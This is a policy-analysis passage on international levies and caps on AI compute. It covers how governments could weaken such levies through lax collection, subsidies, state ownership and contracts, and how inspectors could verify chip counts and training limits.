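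These results concern the least wasteful way to raise money when the taxed activity harms no one else. If it does cause harm, taxing an input can be the right remedy, as with a carbon tax on coal. Albrecht accepts that a compute tax would slow automation and might suit someone who wants less AI. But Albrecht argues that compute may also benefit outsiders, because experience in making chips lowers costs for everyone and cheap computing leads to inventions whose value the chip maker never collects. On that view, the right policy might be a subsidy. Both the harm and the benefit could be real, and a flat levy would tax a medical project at the same rate as a dangerous one.

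An earlier Cato Institute (2026) commentary warns that a tax on AI's inputs builds up as it passes through later products. The buildup depends on how often the tax is charged. If chips account for 4% of a drug company's costs, a single 25% levy on chips adds about 1% to those costs. A tax on each sale of AI services builds up more. If a model developer, a software company and a consultancy each pay 3% and add little of their own to the product, the final customer may pay about 9% more.

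Albrecht also expects little revenue and quotes Korinek as saying much the same. Low revenue is a problem for anyone who wants to fund a basic income, but not necessarily for a levy meant to reduce risk, which could raise very little because it had discouraged so much activity.

Relocation is a problem for either purpose. Albrecht predicts that an American tax would push training to Canada or the Gulf states, and Senator Mike Rounds said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that he would rather have decisions about AI made in the United States than in China. A common rate would solve this problem among the states that joined, unless some of them quietly stopped collecting the tax.

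Korinek and Lockwood allow a compute tax as "only a secondary option" where consumption taxes are limited, according to passages from their working paper quoted in *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They also favour taxing any profits that chip makers earn above a normal return. A tax on only those extra profits would raise money without restraining AI, because it gives chip makers no reason to sell fewer chips.

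### What lax collection would look like

A government can be lenient with its AI companies while still appearing to collect the tax, either by writing generous rules or by applying strict rules generously. The signs of this leniency differ by tax base.

| Tax base | What lax collection could look like | What a foreign inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Classing advanced chips as ordinary ones, or exempting favoured buyers | Taxed purchases that fall short of the makers' and exporters' records |
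| Chip-hours or FLOP | Accepting companies' own logs without checking them | A large data centre that declares very little use |
| Electricity | Treating too much of the power as non-AI use, or ignoring generators on site | A large gap between metered and taxed electricity |
| Tokens | Setting standard rates too low, or seldom demanding full access | The published rates, but not the true token counts |
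| Revenue | Letting companies label AI sales as something else | Taxed sales far below those in published accounts |

A government could easily hide a concession in the standard rates. If a typical answer takes 2,000 tokens and the official standard is 1,200, the company pays 60% of the tax it should, even though its records are in order. A foreign inspector can read the rate in the regulations, but showing that it is too low requires data on typical use, most of which belongs to the companies.

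Thresholds can have a similar effect. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed tax would apply only to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on data centres' gross receipts would exempt "internet infrastructure", corporate IT departments, small data centres and, for all but the largest operators, data centres from before 2024. The Tax Foundation, another think tank, complains that Wyden's proposal leaves key terms undefined. A related bill by Senator Mark Warner uses a 20% AI threshold without explaining how to measure it. Faivre and Cen expect companies to restructure or relabel their systems to stay just outside such boundaries, and a lenient tax office could let them.

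Exemptions for research would matter most under a levy aimed at catastrophic risk, since training a new frontier model is research by any ordinary definition. Defence exemptions would be harder to check because the government would have a reason to keep inspectors out. Albrecht predicts that every exemption will attract lobbyists, and Faivre and Cen cite evidence linking corporate lobbying to lower effective tax rates.

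But exemptions can be made in good faith. Irwin and colleagues, who want the tax to work, include two in their own design. A treaty could list the permitted exemptions and thresholds, so that any addition to them in a country's law would be an obvious breach. Officials could still decide privately that a commercial project counted as research, or assign too few auditors. Tax returns are usually confidential, so other governments would see the law and the total receipts but not these decisions.

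Foreign inspectors would have the best chance of verifying a levy on chips or electricity, because someone other than the taxpayer or its tax office often has a record of them. They would have the least chance with a levy on tokens.

### Collecting at the chip makers

A levy collected before the chips arrived would depend less on tax offices in the countries that buy them. Very few companies design and make the most advanced AI chips, as Sastry and colleagues emphasise, so a levy on their sales would have few taxpayers. It would apply whether the buyer rented out the chips, trained models on them or ran a downloaded model privately. The buyer's government couldn't weaken it by granting exemptions or neglecting audits. Smugglers would not avoid the levy either if the maker had paid it before the chips went missing.

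The United States already collects money in roughly this way on some chips bound for China. Kritik Bakis' commentary *The Case for Taxing AI* (November 2025) described a 15% fee on certain sales and suggested it as a model for taxing AI's inputs. In January 2026 the government introduced a 25% tariff on chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) called the tariff largely a condition for letting Nvidia sell to China.

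H200 chips come mainly from Taiwan but pass through the United States on the way to China. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government collects its 25% share when the chips arrive for a security review. American law bars taxes on exports, and bringing the chips into the country also lets the government treat its share as an import charge, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Stocktwits relays in *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*.

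TechSpot reports that the January terms exempt chips for data centres in the United States from the tariff. Particle.news' *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff and U.S. Testing Route on China‑Bound Nvidia H200* also lists exemptions for startups, public-sector uses and civilian industrial uses outside data centres. It adds that China is limited to less than half the volume American customers buy. The 25% tariff on a $30,000 chip is therefore $7,500 if the chip is going to Shanghai and zero if it is going to a data centre in Texas.

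The arrangement is a partial precedent for collection because it shows that a government can charge a few companies at a single point and inspect the goods there. But a common levy would have to apply equally in Texas and Shanghai, without the exemption for domestic data centres.

Collecting the levy at the factory would also miss some chips. China has its own chip makers, and its government would decide whether to collect from them. Companies would have a strong reason to stock up on chips before the levy began. A maker with high profit margins might absorb part of the levy to keep its customers, and the price of compute would then rise by less than the official rate.

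The states would also have to decide who keeps the money. Suppose a country's companies buy 100,000 chips and the makers pay a levy of $7,500 per chip, or $750 million in all. If the money stays where the chips are made, a buyer's government that wants to refund its companies has to find $750 million elsewhere, much as it would under Hoel's plan for payments to an international agency. But governments that buy many chips would probably demand the revenue as a condition of joining. If they got it, they could return it to their companies at no net cost.

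Either way, governments could still refund the levy. A government could pay its companies $7,500 for each chip they installed, which would reduce the effective levy to zero even though the chip makers' accounts would show that they had paid in full.

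## State subsidies to national AI companies

A government might not need a special refund to cancel a levy on chips, because many governments already lower the price of chips, electricity and rented computing. They do this mostly to attract investment or build up a national AI champion, meaning an AI or chip company that the state favours with money, contracts, ownership or regulation. No common levy exists, so one can only compare today's support with hypothetical levies of different sizes. American tax breaks would more than cancel a mild levy but only a small part of a steep one. Some support in Asia is much larger per hour of computing but reaches fewer companies.

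### Cheaper chips, power and computing

The usual subsidy in the United States is an exemption from sales tax. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026) reports that 37 states exempt data centres' equipment and 11 exempt their electricity. A company's savings grow with its purchases, so these exemptions are marginal subsidies.

In July 2026 Virginia, the largest data centre market in the Western Hemisphere, began charging data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour but kept their sales tax exemption for servers and other equipment (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The exemption saves the buyer of a $30,000 chip about $1,800 in northern Virginia, where the sales tax rate is 6%. If the chip draws one kilowatt around the clock, the new tax costs its owner $96 a year. The tax is due to expire after two years, and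 even over five it would total $482, little more than a quarter of what the exemption saved.

Virginia's electricity tax can raise at most $600 million a year. It reaches that limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and the industry as a whole pays no additional tax on electricity it uses beyond that. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group, puts the cost of the exemption at $1.9 billion in the 2025 budget year and notes that five companies received 82% of the benefit. Lawmakers considered ending the exemption but settled on the electricity tax as a compromise.

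Federal tax breaks are larger in total. Five big technology companies received $75 billion of them in 2025, according to Ramzanali, but that figure overstates how much they would weaken a levy, because companies still pay some of that tax later. A company can deduct the full price of a chip in the year of purchase. At the 21% corporate rate, deducting a $30,000 chip saves $6,300 in tax at once instead of $1,260 a year for five years. At 8% interest, getting the money early is worth about $870.

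In China, some local governments have cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), which relays a *Financial Times* report. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the beneficiaries. These subsidies are the closest existing parallel to offsetting an AI levy. After Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, companies complained to regulators about the higher electricity use of the domestic replacements, and local governments compensated them. If a domestic chip needs 50% more electricity for the same work, halving the electricity price leaves the company's bill a quarter lower than before the switch. Beijing had little reason to object, because the subsidy helped companies make the switch it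 wanted.

Chinese cities also give smaller firms vouchers for computing. Shanghai has set aside 600 million yuan ($84 million) for vouchers that cover up to 80% of rental fees, Tom's Hardware reports. In July 2026, Beijing E-Town (2026), a development zone in the capital, announced a platform that discounts AI models by up to 65% at the point of use. If a 10% token tax applied there, a company that bought $10 of tokens would owe $1 in tax and could receive $6.50 in subsidy. The industry ministry wants cheap computing to reach small firms nationwide by the end of 2028, according to Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs* (2026).

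The subsidy percentages are generous, but the budgets are small. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, Shanghai's whole fund would subsidize about 53 million chip-hours, enough to run 6,000 chips for a year. A voucher also stops lowering the price of extra computing once a company has used it up. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, puts the typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000. For a start-up that rents little computing, a voucher makes each extra hour cheaper. A company that already spends $5 million a year would treat the voucher as a fixed grant and rent the same number of hours. Vouchers could therefore cancel the effect of a levy on small firms, but hardly on the few large developers that a levy against catastrophic risk would mainly target.

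India subsidizes chip-hours directly. The government approved its IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion). The mission pays up to 40% of approved users' computing costs and has advertised chips at ₹65 an hour. If that is the price after a full 40% subsidy, the government pays about ₹43 per chip-hour, a little under half a US dollar.

The European Union announced a plan in February 2025 to mobilise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Public money would cover part of the cost. A fixed contribution to a site would be a lump-sum subsidy, but a contribution that covered a set share of the price of each chip would be a marginal subsidy. Covering a third of the price of a $30,000 chip, for example, would be a subsidy of $10,000 per chip.

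The table converts these measures into a value per chip-hour, assuming that a $30,000 chip draws one kilowatt and runs continuously for five years, or 43,800 hours.

| Support | Further assumption | Worth per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's sales-tax exemption | 6% tax rate | 4 cents |
| Immediate federal tax deduction | 8% interest | 2 cents |
| Half-price electricity in China | Normal price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | 4 cents |
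| EU gigafactory contribution | One third of the chip's price | 23 cents |
| India's subsidized chip-hours | 40% of ₹108 | 45–50 cents |
| Shanghai's vouchers | 80% of a $2 rental fee | $1.60 |

A 25% levy on the same chip would cost 17 cents an hour. The two American measures together are worth about 6 cents, so they would cancel roughly a third of the levy. The electricity tax in Representative Salinas's bill would cost only 1 cent an hour, and Virginia's exemption alone is worth four times as much. India's subsidy would cancel either levy for the users who receive it.

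These figures do not show how much extra computing the subsidies create. The Carl Vinson Institute of Government at the University of Georgia estimated that 70% of Georgia's data centre construction would have gone ahead without the state's sales-tax exemption. An earlier study had assumed only 10%. Some of the other 30% would presumably have been built in another state. Saving a few per cent on equipment seems to influence where companies build more than how much they build. By the same reasoning, a levy of a few per cent in every country would probably reduce construction very little, even if no government offset it.

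### Money for factories and shares

Some of the largest subsidies go to companies that make chips rather than those that use them. The United States gives chip makers a tax credit worth 35% of what they invest in a factory, under the statute that PolicyRisk reproduces. A $20 billion factory would earn a credit of $7 billion. Because the credit grows with investment, it is a marginal subsidy for building factories, but it does not change what a data centre pays under a levy on chip-hours. It could still weaken the levy after a few years if the new factories made chips cheaper, though buyers abroad would benefit too.

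The semiconductor credit applies only if construction begins by the end of 2026. Leddy reports in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* that the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee want to extend it. If they succeed after a levy begins, other governments will have to decide whether the extension counts as a new subsidy.

China relies more on buying shares. Its national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in the third phase, and state banks and investment firms linked to local governments also hold stakes. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reports that this phase increasingly favours packaging, equipment and computing chips. The fund is selling some of its earlier holdings, according to China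 Policy, so adding up the three phases would overstate the support now in place.

A state's purchase of shares in a company is usually a lump-sum subsidy, though it may not be a subsidy if the state pays what a private investor would. Like any fixed grant, it matters most to a company that could not otherwise have raised the money. A plausible example is a Chinese chip maker trying to build what foreign suppliers will no longer sell it. An inspector who checked only the effective levy would find nothing wrong.

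The American government's stake in Intel shows how hard it can be to measure the subsidy in a share purchase. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reports that the money came from grants the government had awarded but not yet paid. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive without giving up any, so the deal was less generous than the grants. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on court documents, reports that the Commerce Department told Intel the deal was not a negotiation. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

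In July, Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* that the Commerce Department planned to require shares from seven more technology companies in return for federal funding. In *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, Deutscher (2026) raised the possibility of extending this approach to AI developers.

### When the state owns the company

State funds in the Gulf own AI companies outright or help found them. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which managed more than $900 billion at the end of 2024, owns the AI company Humain. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and the technology group G42 founded MGX, an investment company that has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI.

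If the state owns all of a company, a levy may only move money between public accounts. If the company pays $100 million in tax, its profit falls by that amount, and the state eventually receives $100 million less in dividends. The tax receipts are genuine and there is no subsidy to find. Managers have a reason to use fewer chip-hours if ministers judge them by profit, but if ministers have told them to build a cluster of a certain size, they will build it and pay the levy.

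Partial ownership weakens the levy much less. If Intel paid $100 million, private shareholders would bear about $90 million of it. But ownership could make a government more lenient. The US government's stake in Intel had risen in value to $42 billion by July 2026, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). A levy that reduced Intel's share price by 10% would lower the value of that stake by about $4 billion.

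A state's promise to rescue a company can weaken a levy before the government has paid anything. Suppose a company borrows the full $30,000 for a chip and repays the principal in five equal yearly instalments. If lenders believe the state would rescue the company, they might charge 5% interest instead of 10%. The company saves $4,500 over the life of the loan, or about 10 cents per chip-hour. Because the total saving grows with every chip the company buys on credit, the promise acts as a marginal subsidy, although the budget may show no cost unless the company fails.

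AI companies have come close to asking for such a promise. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a government "backstop" for the company's borrowing, then said OpenAI was not seeking one. Lenders may still expect state support despite such a denial, especially if they think a company has become too important for the state to let it fail.

### Public contracts and secrecy

Governments also buy AI services. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A contract is not a subsidy if the government pays a fair price for something it needs. An auditor needs a market price to show that the government overpaid, and there may be none for a model adapted to a military network.

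A government can refund a levy through a contract even when the price is fair. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable expenses, and American procurement rules generally treat taxes as allowable. If a contractor used 10 million chip-hours under a levy of 50 cents per chip-hour, it would pay $5 million in tax and could add $5 million to its bill. The tax office would record full payment, and the defence ministry would record an ordinary expense. Under a fixed-price contract signed before the levy began, the company would normally bear the cost.

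State payments to AI companies are much harder to audit when the contracts are classified. An auditor would need to know the contract's terms, how many chip-hours it required, and whether the company used some of that computing time to train its own commercial models. Any of these details could reveal military plans or capabilities. The United States publishes its total intelligence budget but not the individual contracts. Auditors with security clearance could check the accounts, but they would be citizens of the state they were checking, and other governments would have to trust their findings.

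### An illustrative levy of 50 cents

Suppose a country agrees to a levy of $0.50 per chip-hour and collects 80% of it. Support for electricity is worth $0.15 per chip-hour and support for buying chips is worth $0.20. The figures are illustrative and describe no real country. The effective levy is:

**(0.80 × $0.50) − $0.15 − $0.20 = $0.05**

A chip-hour that cost $2.00 before any tax or support now costs $2.05 on average, instead of the $2.50 it would have cost under the full levy. The net increase is a tenth of the nominal rate. To offset this much of the levy, the government would have to be much more generous than the United States is now. The electricity support amounts to free power where the normal price is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the purchase support is close to the EU example in the table. The levy is also steep, at $21,900 over five years on a $30,000 chip.

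The 5 cents applies to a company deciding whether to buy another chip. Once a company owns the chip, it has already received the purchase support, so the effective levy on running the chip for another hour averages 25 cents. The levy would therefore discourage companies from using existing chips more than from buying new ones. The reverse would be better if the aim is to stop companies from assembling ever larger clusters.

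The result changes if both subsidies predate the levy. In that case, the state used to pay companies 35 cents per chip-hour and now charges them a net 5 cents, so the cost of a chip-hour has risen by 40 cents.

| When the support began | Effective levy now | Rise in cost since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All of it after the levy | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Electricity support before, purchase support after | 5 cents | 20 cents |
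| All of it before the levy | 5 cents | 40 cents |

If the baseline is zero, the country in every row has delivered 5 of the promised 50 cents. If the baseline is the earlier level of support, the country in the last row has delivered 40 cents and fell short only because of lax collection.

An agreement that accepted all existing support could leave some of it in place for more than two decades. Virginia's exemption, for example, runs until 2035, and companies that invest enough can extend it to 2040 or 2050.

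The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that these exemptions are not subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax and data centres only receive the usual treatment. That is a reasonable objection to calling the exemption favouritism, but a general exemption lowers the price of a chip just as much as a special one, so either kind works against a policy meant to make computing more expensive.

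### What cheaper compute does to safety

Offsetting might also change how much AI developers spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize unless a disaster occurs, in which case everyone bears a cost. Performance *p* and safety *s* depend on compute as follows:

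**p = B × Xₚ^β  and  s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)**

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and for safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow as the developer uses more of it. The crucial quantity is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. In the basic version, each developer avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), and the chance of no disaster is the product of these probabilities.

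When the developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that raising the price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. This multiplies its safety level by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, that factor is about 0.71, so the developer becomes less safe despite doubling its safety spending. A levy that made it buy less compute would therefore make it safer. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is about 1.19, and the same levy would make the developer less safe.

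When one state subsidizes its own developer, only that developer's price falls. Unless θ is low, a modest subsidy makes a disaster more likely. A very large one makes it less likely, because the rival can barely compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from extreme cases to moderate ones.

A subsidy that refunds a levy is more likely to be modest than large. Even a large one might not bring the safety the model predicts, because rival states could match it. If they did, compute would become cheaper for everyone, which makes a disaster more likely whenever θ exceeds α/β. The model's prediction of safety also assumes developers care about performance only because it helps them win. It can fail if they want more powerful AI for its own sake, as a state with military aims might well do.

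A subsidy's effect on safety also depends on which developer receives it. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halves its recipient's price. If safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves, subsidizing the more productive developer is safer than subsidizing the less productive one, but subsidizing neither is safest.

The model gives a reason to worry about offsetting but does not measure the danger. Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically at selected values instead of proving them, and the developers in their model cannot enter or leave the race. They also cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve with size at similar rates, as a possible case where cheaper compute would increase safety.

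### What trade rules require

Governments must already report many subsidies to one another. The World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement, in force since 1995, covers grants, loans, guarantees, forgone tax, and share purchases on terms that a private investor would not accept, whether they come from national or regional governments. Members must report subsidies that favour particular companies or industries, including, where possible, the amount per unit, which is the figure an inspector would need for a levy on chips.

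In recent rounds roughly half of the WTO's members have failed to report their subsidies on time, and they face no fine for it. Another member can report the subsidies instead, but it has to find them first. The United States did this in 2011, when it listed about 200 Chinese programmes.

A country can charge a countervailing duty on subsidized imports that harm its own producers, to cancel the advantage the subsidy gives. These duties can apply even when the subsidy is disguised. In 2003 the United States imposed a duty of about 44% on memory chips from the South Korean company Hynix, after finding that the Korean government had directed banks to bail it out. WTO rules also prohibit subsidies that require companies to use domestic goods instead of imported ones. China's cheap electricity for data centres that use domestic chips appears to be such a subsidy.

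AI services fit these rules badly because the subsidies agreement covers trade in goods. A company that uses a foreign AI model over the internet imports a service, so customs officers have no shipment on which to charge the duty. The WTO agreement on services commits members to negotiate about subsidies but does not limit subsidies in the same way. The subsidies agreement also lists government purchases of goods, but not of services, among possible subsidies, so an overpriced government contract for AI services may fall outside it.

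Trade rules are even harder to apply to defence spending, because they allow a government to withhold information it considers essential to its security. Countervailing duties protect competing domestic producers, whereas a levy against catastrophic risk would need to discourage training that takes place entirely inside the subsidizing country and produces no exports.

### How much is already visible

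Large subsidies are difficult to hide, which is the best reply to these objections. A tax break attracts investment only if companies know about it, so governments advertise it. Beijing E-Town publishes the size of its discount, and Intel's securities filings give the number and price of the shares the US government bought. The think tank CFR lists $26.7 billion of American investments across 30 ownership deals, although Roytburg found no consolidated government ledger of them.

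An inspector also needs to know the terms of a subsidy more than its total cost. Fourteen American states with data centre tax exemptions publish no comprehensive annual figure for lost revenue, according to findings by the watchdog Good Jobs First that AutoInformed republished. But anyone can work out the subsidy on each chip by reading the exemption in state law and multiplying the tax rate by the chip's price.

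Even published totals can mislead. AJC (2026) reports that in 2023 Texas expected its exemption to cost about $130 million in 2025, but the actual figure exceeded $1 billion. Ohio's losses rose from $555 million in 2024 to $1.6 billion in 2025. A foreign government might mistake such a jump for a secret refund, when the main cause could be companies buying far more equipment under the same rules.

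Individually negotiated deals are harder to see. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found that most of the incentives the state had adopted since 2018 were custom grants. Only 11 states disclose which companies receive data centre tax breaks, according to Fortune (2026). In Louisiana, the tax breaks for Meta's Hyperion data centre went to a Meta affiliate called Laidley LLC. Published electricity prices may not show what a large data centre pays, because it may negotiate its own rate. Private companies in which the government holds shares file no public accounts. IMF staff reviewing a national budget would not necessarily find any of these terms.

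Disclosure can also turn voters against subsidies. At least 25 American states considered bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict tax breaks for data centres, and eight passed them, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Maine repealed all of its data-centre tax breaks. Ohio's governor paused new applications after the state released its latest losses, and Minnesota lawmakers proposed a ban on non-disclosure agreements for subsidized projects. Such domestic pressure could limit offsetting without foreign inspectors, though voters have less information about support that comes through a sovereign fund or a classified contract.

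## How compute could be counted under a cap

An inspector checking a levy on computing has to find the subsidies as well as the tax. An inspector checking a compute cap could ignore the money, because a subsidized chip counts the same as any other. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute suits this kind of check because large amounts of it are easy to detect and measure. Later research mostly supports them on big data centres and newly made chips, but less so on chips that companies have already sold and on what owners do with the chips they have. No state has tried this under a real cap, so the evidence comes from export controls, draft agreements and engineering studies.

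### What a cap could limit

A cap could limit the number of chips a country holds, the size of any one cluster (chips connected to work on one task), the power capacity of data centres, or the number of operations in a single training run.

To check the number of chips, an inspector needs a list of them by model, owner and location, and must be able to visit the sites. To check a limit on cluster size, the inspector must also see how the chips are cabled together, because the same 10,000 chips could form one cluster or a hundred. Power capacity is the easiest to see from outside, in grid connections, transformers and cooling equipment, but it is a loose measure of computing. Ten megawatts will run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the same power will support more computing if the owner replaces them with a more efficient model.

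Inspectors can examine chips, cables and transformers on site, but a training run may be over before they arrive. It then leaves only a record of use in logs, invoices and electricity readings, most of which the developer holds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, governments checking an agreement would benefit from knowing where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do. Inspectors can check a limit on chips held by knowing where the chips are, but to check a limit on training runs they also need to know how the chips are used.

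MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. Inspectors would have to approve new runs above 10²² operations. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility.

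The limit on chips supports the limit on operations, because a given set of chips can do only so much in a given time:

**most operations possible = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × time**

Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half of their top speed for low-precision arithmetic. At that rate, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner with 16 unmonitored chips could not practically break the ban. A cluster of 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days, and one of 100,000 in less than three hours. Counting chips is therefore enough to police small owners, but at a very large data centre inspectors would have to know what the chips did over periods of a few hours.

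Proposals differ on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, four of which set an absolute limit on training. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. At the highest of these limits, 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to exceed it, and 100,000 would need almost four months. Under that limit, inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find.

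MIRI's draft would also let the coalition limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Inspectors could check this limit at a small number of factories, but it would not cover chips that already exist.

### Two permit schemes

Christoph proposes a permit scheme in which independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A run using 10 units of compute might need 15 permits from a careless developer and 5 from a careful one. This rewards safety work, but a cap on permits would no longer fix the total amount of compute. With 100 permits in circulation, developers could use 67 units if every multiplier were 1.5, and 200 if every multiplier were 0.5. A government that wanted to help its national AI champion could press the evaluators for a lower multiplier instead of paying a subsidy, and other states would have to dispute a judgement about safety rather than a count of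 compute. An international version would need either common evaluators or a second limit on unweighted compute.

Christoph would enforce the permits with random audits and escalating penalties, so that obeying costs less than cheating. If the permits for a run cost $10 million and auditors check one run in five, the penalty has to be at least $50 million, assuming an audit always finds the violation. Money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in poorer countries. Christoph also lists problems a regulator would have to solve, including defining a high-stakes run and stopping developers from splitting their work to stay below the threshold.

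*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a permit scheme to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. A public body would hand out free annual allowances of electrical power, which would cover only the running of models for customers. Bornstein and Bedi leave training out because they think capping it would be harsh and would damage research, so their scheme would not restrain the development of more dangerous systems.

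It is also less of a cap than its name implies, because the total number of allowances grows with the industry's output. A company's allowance would be its output, measured in operations, multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per operation and by an adjustment factor for that company. Suppose the benchmark is one watt per unit of output and a company needs only 0.8. If it produces 100 units, it receives 100 allowances, uses 80 and sells 20. If it doubles its output, it receives 200 and sells 40.

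Bornstein and Bedi do prove that companies would compute less under their scheme, but the proof treats each company's allowance as fixed. In their model a company that performs *x* operations loses 1/*x*ᵏ from imperfect results and pays a cost *a* for each operation. Its best choice is:

**without permits: x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))**

**with permits at price b: x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))**

If *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, the company halves its computing, from 1 to 0.5. But if the allowance follows current output, as in the allocation formula, a company that exactly meets the benchmark gets one more allowance for each one it uses. The permit price then cancels out, and the company's computing returns to 1. The company that needs only 0.8 watts earns a surplus on every operation and doubles its computing to 2. Basing the allowance on past output would delay this effect but not remove it.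 A cap meant to reduce danger would need a total allowance that does not grow when companies compute more.

Both schemes require someone to measure use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

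### A balance sheet for chips

Counting chips is simpler because it resembles the stocktaking that companies and nuclear inspectors already do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers how each of the agency's methods might apply to AI. One of the basic methods is the material balance. Inspectors start with what a state had, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find.

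Suppose a country has three factories that make 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000 AI chips in a year. The figures are invented.

| Item | Chips | Who else should have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 1,000,000 | Chip makers, from past sales |
| Made at the three factories | + 600,000 | Suppliers of memory and other parts |
| Imports | + 150,000 | Exporting countries |
| Exports | − 350,000 | Importing countries |
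| Retired, with proof of destruction | − 80,000 | Inspectors who were present |
| **Stock that should exist** | **1,320,000** | |
| Found installed in data centres | 1,270,000 | |
| Found in warehouses or in transit | 30,000 | |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **20,000** | |

The remaining 20,000 H100s are only 1.5% of the stock, but they could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, so inspectors would want an explanation. The government might reply that the chips broke and their owners scrapped them. That would not be enough under MIRI's draft, because a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

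Trade figures can be used as another check. If the importing countries recorded only 345,000 arrivals, then 5,000 of the reported exports either never left or went missing on the way. If they never left, the country should have 1,325,000 chips, and the remainder rises to 25,000.

Inspectors can check the number of chips factories report making against the supplies they received. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make. If each chip takes five stacks and the factories received 3.2 million, they could have made 640,000 chips. If they reported only 600,000, inspectors could ask them about the other 40,000, though spoiled parts or unused stock might explain the difference.

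Inspectors would not have to read every serial number. If 20,000 of 1.32 million registered chips were missing, a random sample of 200 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip in 1,000 were missing, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes random checks of this kind from a chip's manufacture to its destruction. Such checks cannot find chips that were never registered.

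MIRI's draft would give each state 120 days to hand over its first register and then require an update at least every 90 days. To move chips, a state would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors would monitor new chips from fabrication onward, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

Taiwan, the main maker of advanced AI chips, lacks the diplomatic recognition to join many treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, which they think could serve as a model. Chinese chip makers would be harder to monitor because Beijing controls access to the factories and outsiders know less about their output.

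### How chips differ from coal

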